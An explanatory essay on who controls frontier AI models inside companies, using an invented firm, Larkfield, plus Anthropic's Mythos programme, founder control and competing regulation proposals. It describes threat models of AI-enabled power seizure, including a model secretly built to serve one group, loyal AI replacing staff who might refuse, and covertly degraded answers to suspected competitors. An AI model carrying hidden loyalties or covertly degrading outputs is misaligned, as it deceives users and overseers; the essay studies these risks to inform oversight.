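# How small teams in control of a frontier AI system decide, and what can check them

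## What a small team inside an AI company controls

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their newest models are frontier systems, which means they are among the most capable that exist at the time, whether or not the public can use them. The companies employ thousands of people, but a much smaller number decide what a new model learns to do, who may use it and how much outsiders hear about it. Is it safe to leave those decisions to so few people, and if not, what could stop them? The question concerns people and institutions more than software, and much of the evidence comes from politics, psychology, weapons programmes and company law.

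In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power and define it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power in this sense doesn't require a senior position, so a systems administrator who can copy one set of files may, for some purposes, have more of it than a director who attends four board meetings a year.

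### The levers and who holds them

Companies publish little about how they divide these powers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies organise their own use of their models. Any account of which job titles hold which powers therefore relies more on ordinary practice in technology companies than on documents.

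Everything else a small team controls depends on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model without the company's help or knowledge. Security and infrastructure staff usually control the servers that store the weights, and the researchers who train and test the model also need some access. All of them are insiders, meaning anyone whose job gives them access to the weights, the training process, the computers or decisions about any of these.

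The chief executive and the head of research usually decide together how to divide scarce computing power among training new models, serving customers and the company's own projects. This decision matters more than an ordinary budget because a finished model can run in as many copies as the chips allow, so a team that gets ten times the chips gets something like ten times the staff.

Research leaders also choose the examples the model learns from, the conduct that training rewards, and the written rules on what the model should refuse and whose instructions it should put first. Safety and policy staff often draft those rules. Even after training, a company's own users can sometimes rewrite a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every task) or adjust its behavioural guidelines, whereas customers get metered and logged access with few permissions (Kwon and Casper,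 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). An employee with the right permissions could make an internal system cause harm, either on purpose or by accident with a badly written prompt.

Frontier companies train the models their customers use to refuse dangerous requests, and filters catch some of what gets through. Refusals are a small check on the user. The companies often also keep "helpful-only" versions without these safeguards, which comply with any request, for research that refusals would hinder. Research and security heads normally decide who may use these versions.

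Such versions are part of a wider practice called internal deployment, in which a company uses its own model internally, often before release and with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development, when staff are still building the tool. An internally deployed model already does useful work. It may read the company's private code, write code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Team leaders probably make most of the day-to-day choices about this use, within limits that the research and security heads set. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code, and another that its model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Internal use can also affect people outside the company. Elon Musk has written that Grok, the model built by his company xAI,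 will go through more than 100 million posts and videos a day to match users with content, so whoever writes Grok's instructions for that job has some influence over what those users see.

The chief executive normally decides whether to release a model to customers or the public. In some companies a board or safety committee can object, but how much effect an objection has depends on the company's charter.

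Chief executives, with their legal and communications staff, also decide what the company tells outsiders. Once a model is released, outsiders can learn about it from user complaints, academic tests and rivals' analysis. Kwon and Casper write that information about a model used internally gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it, and the law on such use still has gaps.

Outsiders may have no way to check what an AI company says about its use of their data. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was in this position in a dispute with OpenAI in September 2026. He and a colleague had worked for nearly a year on problems closely related to one that an OpenAI model then solved. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained the model on them. According to his account, quoted by the software developer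 Willison in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer a second question, about training. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports OpenAI's public position that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

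### How many people it takes

In political science, a winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose agreement is enough to carry out a decision, and a veto player is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop it. The number of people needed to approve a decision can differ a good deal from the number needed to block it. If any two of five administrators can open a vault, four must refuse to keep it shut. In general, if any *k* of *n* people can approve something, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, and nobody is a veto player unless *k* equals *n*.

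Larkfield, an invented company, has a chief executive, a research head, a security head and a board of five directors that decides by majority. The chief executive is one of the directors, and the other four do not work at the company. The research head runs training. The security head administers the servers and can grant or withdraw anyone's permissions.

| Decision at Larkfield | Fewest people who can carry it out | Who can stop it |
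|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | 1: the security head | The security head |
| Change the training aims quietly | 1: the research head | The research head; others only if they find out |
| Change the training aims openly | 2: the research head and the chief executive | Either of the two |
| Release the model | 4: the research head, the chief executive and two more directors | The research head, the chief executive, or any three of the other four directors |

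At Larkfield, the security head controls the server permissions that prevent people from copying the weights to an outside machine. The company's handbook also requires the chief executive's signature for any such copy. If the chief executive refuses to sign, copying the weights would breach policy but be just as easy. The chief executive and the research head each need the security head's help to make a copy. The security head can refuse, but the chief executive can then dismiss the security head and appoint somebody more obliging. Larkfield could raise the number of people needed to copy the weights from one to two with a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part, provided that the software enforces it.

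The training aims are harder to guard. The chief executive is supposed to agree to any change the research head proposes, but the research head already has the data, the code and the chips, and the chief executive reads only a summary. The security head has no grounds to intervene, since no file leaves the company and nobody exceeds their permissions. The board sees the finished product and perhaps a slide about it. Today the research head would probably need a few engineers to carry out an unusual request, and any of them might ask what it was for. If AI systems take over the engineers' work, nobody may be left to ask, which is part of the worry about AI-enabled coups. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have historically depended on generals and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, and that loyal AI systems could weaken both kinds of dependence.

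Larkfield's rules for a release require the research head to certify the safety tests, the chief executive to propose a date and the five-member board to vote. The chief executive sits on the board and needs two other votes for a majority. The security head has no formal say, but if the security head posted the weights on the internet, that would release the model without anyone else's approval.

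Larkfield's protections are strongest around releasing a model, which everyone would notice anyway. Acts that outsiders might never discover require only one person each. Withholding a model requires no vote, because the chief executive can just never propose a release date while internal use continues. Real companies may well have tighter controls than Larkfield, but outsiders can rarely confirm this.

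### Why the leverage can come suddenly

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from a model that its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an "internal frontier model". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the collection held 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI sells to subscribers. People with access to the model could therefore produce new mathematics with little effort or computing. Everyone else could read the papers and check many of the proofs by computer,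 but could not put their own questions to the model. OpenAI said it was working to release the model.

The same model had made its public debut four weeks earlier, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. This settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Pioneer reported that the model had been in training only since late August. On 1 September, after rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set it to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once, and the proof was ready after about 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) confirmed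 that the agents ran on a model not available to the public.

This leverage appeared within days and surprised the people who held it. It arose because the new model was much better than the old one (OpenAI spoke of a "step change") and because its operators could multiply it a hundredfold by assigning more chips, without hiring or persuading anyone. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, by contrast, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and argues that having to convince a workforce that a project is at least acceptable has restrained those in charge.

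In this instance, OpenAI announced the model's first great result within weeks of the start of training. The usual lag seems to be longer. In July 2025 Brown wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced, that staff at a frontier company usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else". Brown was describing an exception, a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and surprised even many OpenAI researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that a small team had built it and that the company did not plan to release it, or anything similar, in the coming months. So a team can know what a model can do before its own colleagues do, and a company can know before the public does.

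In a more ordinary case, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, presented results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the model's public release to early September. In all these cases, outsiders learned of the model because OpenAI wanted to show what it could do. A theorem also gives whoever proves it little power over others. A company whose model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems would have more reason to keep it secret and would gain more from a few weeks' head start.

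According to Stead and Hobbs, a lead can build up gradually, widen rapidly if AI begins to improve AI inside one laboratory, or change hands instantly if someone hacks the systems, gives them a hidden loyalty or takes control by force.

### Three dangers

People with these powers could do harm without meaning to. A chief executive acting in good faith could release a model because of a faulty safety test, or hold back something the world badly needs. The OpenAI episodes show how easily insiders misjudge what they have. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a paper of 24 November by another unnamed internal model, on the speed of matrix multiplication. On the way to its main result, the model had answered a question open since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out. That oversight was harmless, but staff could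 overlook a dangerous ability in the same way.

Gradual self-serving is harder to identify, because there may be no moment when anyone decides to do wrong. A favoured project might get some extra chips. A founder's friend might get early access for what seems a good reason, and the model's rules might become slightly less generous towards criticism of the company. 80,000 Hours imagines where this might lead in a story about a company called Apex AI, which supplies a government council with its security systems and AI advisers. These systems quietly favour Apex, and its executives get their way through "thousands of subtle nudges". By the end of the story, the executives could seize control outright but don't need to.

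In a deliberate seizure, someone sets out to gain power and uses the model to do it. This is the most straightforward of the dangers, but it has the least direct evidence, since nobody has yet used a frontier system to take over a government or a company. 80,000 Hours discusses one route, a secret loyalty, in which an AI system is deliberately built to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its institution. At Larkfield, the research head could attempt this alone. Someone doing so would also sign the code of conduct and reassure the board, so safeguards that rely on honesty would fail.

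The same act can belong under any of these headings. Suppose Larkfield's security head copies the weights to a private server. The server logs would look the same whether the copy was a foolish backup, something to bargain with when the next contract came up, or the start of a plan to run the model in secret.

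## The case for leaving control with a few careful people

Though many people would want to add names to Larkfield's table, some would leave it roughly as it is. They would say that a dangerous tool gets more dangerous with every person who has access to it, and that the people who built a frontier system understand it better than any committee that might supervise them. They would rather choose a few people with great care and then let them work.

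Companies mix this view with others. Anthropic comes fairly close to it, although an outside trust elects most of its directors. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public, and later that year its founders explained to investors why they meant to keep control of the company.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. According to Quartz (2026), the company's reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Attackers and defenders would both want a list of such flaws, so Anthropic proposed to give defenders a head start.

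Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for using the model. People without access could still read about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of its abilities, the company's first for a model it was not selling commercially.

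In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company had worked with the US government, the security industry and its existing partners before the expansion, but it set the criterion, made the estimates and ran the programme itself.

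Anthropic gave two reasons for delaying general release. As far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected many rivals to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had only a short time to prepare. It later built a line of models called Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses, so that it could sell similar abilities more widely.

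Whoever draws up such a list decides who goes unprotected. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations. Some of those had business ties to the company. Broadcom, a launch partner, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). These ties don't show favouritism, since any sensible list of critical software firms would include several of Anthropic's suppliers, but outsiders can't easily rule it out.

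Defenders of Glasswing can reply that fixing widely used code protects everyone who runs it, and that open access would have helped attackers just as quickly. The early results partly support them. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic identified checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck.

### Fewer people who can steal or leak

Part of the argument from secrecy is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing or leaking them, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten people and 63% for a thousand. The managers of the Manhattan Project reasoned similarly when they told most workers only what their own jobs required.

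This sum leaves out thieves from outside the company. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a news aggregator's page, lists a report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite tight controls. The report is thin, but it fits the general worry that a short list of approved users makes a valuable target.

The argument for limiting access to a few people is much stronger for a model's weights than for ordinary use, because a company can cancel a stolen login but nobody can recall stolen weights. Glasswing's partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and did not receive the weights.

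The arithmetic also leaves out the value of insiders as witnesses. Cutting the access list from a thousand people to ten removes 990 who might leak, but those same people might have noticed one of the ten misusing the model. Supporters of tight access would answer that people can watch for misuse without access to the model itself. For example, a company could let a hundred people read the access logs while only three can touch the weights. That would answer the objection only at companies that set up this kind of monitoring.

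### Quick decisions with names attached

A small group can meet within the hour. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for judging how dangerous a model is, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Two people can settle such a matter overnight, which a legislature cannot do. That speed matters because AI systems can produce significant results within days. OpenAI's agents needed only about 88 hours for their proof on fluid motion.

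But two people can also approve a launch overnight. Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a launch date and reserved the computing power for it. The safety team wants more tests, while the finance chief sees a shortfall coming in the quarter's accounts. Being able to stop quickly doesn't help if the person with that power doesn't want to use it. Sharma therefore suggests that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch, to learn whether a pause would cause a financial crisis.

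Supporters of small-group control would say that a large board feels the same pressure and meets less often. They can also cite Mythos, which a small leadership group held back. But that pause cost Anthropic less money than the one Sharma has in mind would, because Anthropic kept selling its other models and charged Glasswing's participants for Mythos.

A company could let any one of five officers halt a release and require all five to agree before it resumes. Speed is therefore a good reason to let a few people halt a release, but a weaker reason to let them proceed alone. The exception is an emergency in which delay does harm, which is how Anthropic saw the need to get Mythos to defenders.

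Small groups also make it easier to know whom to blame. When two named officers approve a plan, neither can later attribute the decision to a large committee. Critics accept this but ask what anyone could do about a bad decision. Sharma points out that outside shareholders who want to enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust in court must together hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year beforehand and throughout the case. A member of the public harmed by a decision may know who made it but have no say in whether that person keeps the job.

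One reply is that publicity provides some oversight. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that a stock-market listing would bring out much more information, because many more people would be asking questions and the company would want investors' trust. This is plausible for accidents and product delays. Investors are less likely to ask about a quiet change in what a model learns to value, since few of them would know about it.

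Anthropic requires more than two signatures when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that rivals' systems create much of the danger anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. The company seems to have decided that the people who most want to believe this argument shouldn't judge it alone, because it is too convenient for them.

### Founders who can refuse investors

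In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it completed the sale in November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel" and presents it as consistent with its commitment to safety. The law Anthropic is incorporated under requires it to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

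Anthropic's founders justify their control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The company warned investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. After most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once commonly used against hostile takeovers. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* links this arrangement to Anthropic's long-standing fear that AI could fall into authoritarian hands.

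Gadinis gives Twitter as an example of what founders might fear. In 2022 its directors could have believed that Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum and still had a duty to sell, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Founders with secure votes and a public-benefit charter would have more room to refuse.

Supporters would add that no founder can use the special share alone, because a majority of the seven directs it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. The seven also left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, which admirers take as a sign that they will give up a good position for their convictions.

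But founders who can ignore investors pressing for profit can also ignore those pressing for safety. Meta, whose founder also has controlling votes, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Anthropic's defenders would have little evidence if they answered that most investors want growth, so insulation from them favours caution on balance. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. The figures suggest that investors needn't lose money under such an arrangement, but they don't measure caution.

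The company also faces pressure from sources other than investors. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which the company will have to pay whoever holds the votes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading by a writer who follows the industry closely, concludes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, and that it will not slow down by itself. The founders also have their own money at stake. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would still leave about $4 billion.

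The founders' best answer is modest. Their voting control doesn't remove the pressure from leases and rivals, but somebody has to be able to accept a loss, and a company that investors could overrule would face pressure from them as well.

### Why not the government?

Defenders of private control think a government takeover of the most capable systems would be more frightening than the problem it was meant to solve. A chief executive has no police force, and a company that abuses its model still faces courts and regulators. A government that owned the model would have it in addition to an army, a tax office and the power to arrest people. In some published estimates, heads of government are a larger danger than company leaders.

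Those who favour leaving control with a few careful people can cite Anthropic's experience. Earlier in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which it could not have done if the government had owned the models.

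However, voters can remove a government and judges can overrule it, while nobody outside Anthropic can vote its founders out. Private ownership also doesn't stop the government from overriding a company's decisions about who can use its models. After Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to it and to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

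Defenders would distinguish between switching a model off and using it. The directive stopped Anthropic's customers from using Mythos 5, but it did not give officials a copy to run as they liked. This difference favours regulation over public ownership. It is less clear how long the difference would last in a crisis, because a government that can close a company's main business overnight is in a strong position to ask for other things.

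### What has to be true

All of these arguments depend on the people in charge staying careful once they have power. Anthropic's founders chose one another when they were starting a small company, and they still run it now that governments treat its models as strategic goods. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" whose members sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in them might not ask the right questions. Checking that person's intentions would not reveal the problem, because they would still be sincere.

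This view also depends on someone noticing when the careful people are wrong. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, usefully challenges Anthropic's employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. They would find it harder to adjust a written answer afterwards. But the evidence would still have to reach them, and the secrecy that helps prevent theft can also keep bad news from the employees who would act on it.

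## The case for dividing or removing their power

Even if Larkfield's three executives were all very careful when they started work, critics of small-team control would still object, because the company has no protection if one of them changes, or makes an honest mistake and never learns of it. The critics disagree about the remedy. Some would leave the team in charge but make it harder for any member to act alone. Others want a public authority that can inspect the company and order it to stop. Still others would give many more people access to frontier systems, so that working inside the company mattered less.

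The same person can hold more than one of these views. Dario Amodei wants both tighter internal controls and a regulator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an international authority in July 2026 and warned in August against trading liberty for safety.

### Binding the team from inside

Supporters of internal controls accept much of the case for a small team. They agree that the staff understand the models better than outsiders do, and that giving more people access makes theft more likely. But they object that one person at Larkfield can copy the weights or alter the training aims. The company is relying on that person's character alone, when it could fairly easily require a second person's approval too.

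Besides a two-person rule for copying the weights, Larkfield could record every change to the training data in a log that the research head can't edit, and have a board committee with no executives read it. The directors would need help understanding it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a permanent team of auditors inside the company, who would check the models, the systems built around them and the way the company makes decisions. Such a team could keep checking all of these as they change, which a single test before release can't do.

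In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI companies need more separation of power than private businesses usually have. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the company's directors, and he wants the industry to go further. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that each company publish a map of its governance and a register of its decisions. Publishing these would reveal little about the models to rivals but would let outsiders draw up a table like Larkfield's for a real company.

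Few companies had committed to much of this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that AI companies publish. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, at 90% each, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Microsoft scored highest for independent internal audit, at 50%. The scores measure written promises, so a high score doesn't mean that a committee has ever refused anything. Six companies have since told the White House that they will aim to convene independent board committees by the end of January 2027, but the pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

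The main drawback of this approach is that insiders may collude. Larkfield's second approver works at Larkfield too. The chief executive can dismiss the security head, and all three executives probably own shares that will rise if the model ships on time. Even without agreeing to collude, the security head may approve the research head's request because the last forty were fine, or because refusing would make the next week unpleasant.

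Supporters reply that a wrongdoer who needs a partner takes a risk by asking for one. If changing the training aims required the security head's approval, the research head would risk being refused and reported to the board. A log prolongs that risk, since someone may read it years later. The company can also choose approvers whose pay and careers don't depend on the person making the request.

These replies hold if only one executive, or perhaps two, has bad intentions. If Larkfield's whole leadership and its board want the same bad thing, the internal controls will record it but do little to stop it.

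### A public authority that can inspect and stop

People who want a public authority think a company shouldn't make choices with such wide effects, however well it arranges its committees. Altman, who runs the San Francisco company OpenAI, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the most important decisions about how the technology is used should be settled by democratic processes, "not by a small number of companies in San Francisco" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

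Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each set out a written plan. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares each plan to an existing institution. Amodei's resembles the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Hassabis's resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Altman's resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All three men want outsiders to test frontier models before the public gets them, and they want the United States to lead.

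Amodei published first, in June. Anthropic had previously asked governments mainly for transparency laws, because it thought that rules written before the risks were clear would miss them. Amodei argues that this reason for waiting no longer holds after Mythos Preview. He wants compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers.

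Axios describes this as a federal agency with power to block a release from its first day. The accompanying proposal from Anthropic (2026) is less definite about that power. It offers legislators a range of options and suggests that they could start with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency could act only by suing. Under another, it could act only if the company's risk assessment or an independent evaluator found a model dangerous, or if there was a fault in how the assessment or evaluation was done. The proposal would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

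Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

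The idea spread quickly. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters. *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that within three days the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. In September, however, the companies and the White House settled on a voluntary accord. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

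One of the two parts of Altman's plan is an international forum, which he described in the *Financial Times* and had already raised with heads of government at the G7 summit in June. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman called it a possible "governance mechanism over the labs" but left enforcement open.

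The other part is a national blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews it clause by clause. Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would have to examine the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the check most when the agency was busiest, and suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead.

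The differences are clearest in a hard case. Suppose tests show that Larkfield's new model gives real help in making a biological weapon, and the chief executive wants to release it anyway.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What could happen to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | The government could block it or reverse it |
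| Hassabis | A standards body funded mostly by industry, under federal oversight | At first the review would be voluntary; later, failure would keep the model out of the US market |
| OpenAI's national blueprint | CAISI | Larkfield could go ahead after publishing the findings and its response |
| Altman's forum | An international body led by the United States | Larkfield might lose the access that members enjoy |

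OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to replace the states' rules on frontier safety with a national standard. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal tests were ready.

All of these plans focus on release, when a model is already visible. They would do less about a research head who quietly changes what an unreleased model learns to value. Kwon and Casper describe companies' internal use of models as hidden from governments, and that use also shapes what the companies sell next. The plans do cover internal models to some extent. Anthropic's would make companies report every six months on any internal model that is substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and OpenAI's would send approved assessors to look at highly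 capable internal systems. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outsiders would assess a company's governance as well as its handling of risk.

Critics of a public authority fear that the companies will capture it. Axios points out that large companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through certification, while start-ups would struggle. Khan sees a less obvious route to capture in the tests, because under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI would develop its measurements with the companies and rely partly on data they supplied. Whoever decides which results count as dangerous has much of the power that the law appears to give the regulator. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies it examines, since few others have the expertise.

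Defenders have answers to this. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that no company can choose a lenient one. Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself instead of having companies pay their own examiners. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to any process the companies propose. These measures would help, but none closes the pay gap between a government laboratory and a frontier company.

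The other fear is that officials will misuse the power. In June the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from an American advocacy group, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. An administration can also use such a scheme to punish a company that has annoyed it. Controls on the government's own use of AI are weak as well, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Legislatures often lack the access and skill to oversee that use, and AI could replace officials who might refuse unlawful orders.

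Supporters of regulation can also use the June episode to argue that the government already has the power to interfere and that a statute could limit it. Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would let companies challenge its decisions quickly in court. This is a good answer as long as courts are independent and officials obey them. Amodei doesn't rely on it alone, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall objects to leaving the technology to a few powerful states or a few companies, and wants an international agency. That would make it harder for one president to misuse the power, but rival governments would have to agree on when to use it.

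### Letting many more people in

A team that alone has a powerful model can do things that nobody else can match or even check. If thousands of other people had the model too, the team would lose much of that advantage, and it would matter less whether its members were wise. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a moderate version of this argument in July 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and understands why this makes restricted access attractive. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat concentration as a cure, because it is also a danger.

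Konwinski's example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to worsen some of its product's answers, without telling users, when they seemed to be training competing systems. Researchers protested and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski cares less about whether the policy was bad than about Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to decide. He thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful people, but that good intentions don't amount to a system of governance.

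Konwinski also argues that wider access makes AI safer. Medicine and aviation improved because capable people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes, and he wants the same for AI because, in his words, "safety is error correction." He compares AI with the early internet, which Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others kept open when large companies had reason to close it. The comparison is better evidence about innovation than about safety, since nobody could use a network protocol to design a pathogen.

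Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He rejects "openness at all costs" and concedes that the commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons would give outsiders a better chance of catching a company's errors, but the company would still have exclusive use of its newest model unless it gave the commons early access. Konwinski doesn't explain what would make a company do that.

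Altman shares the worry. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he said that fear of AI escaping human control might lead people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and so leave control with a few companies or people. In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) interprets this as a criticism of Amodei and reports that Altman opposes the move towards more government regulation. That opposition is hard to reconcile with the July call for an authority over the companies. It is more consistent with OpenAI's national blueprint, which lets officials examine a model but not stop it.

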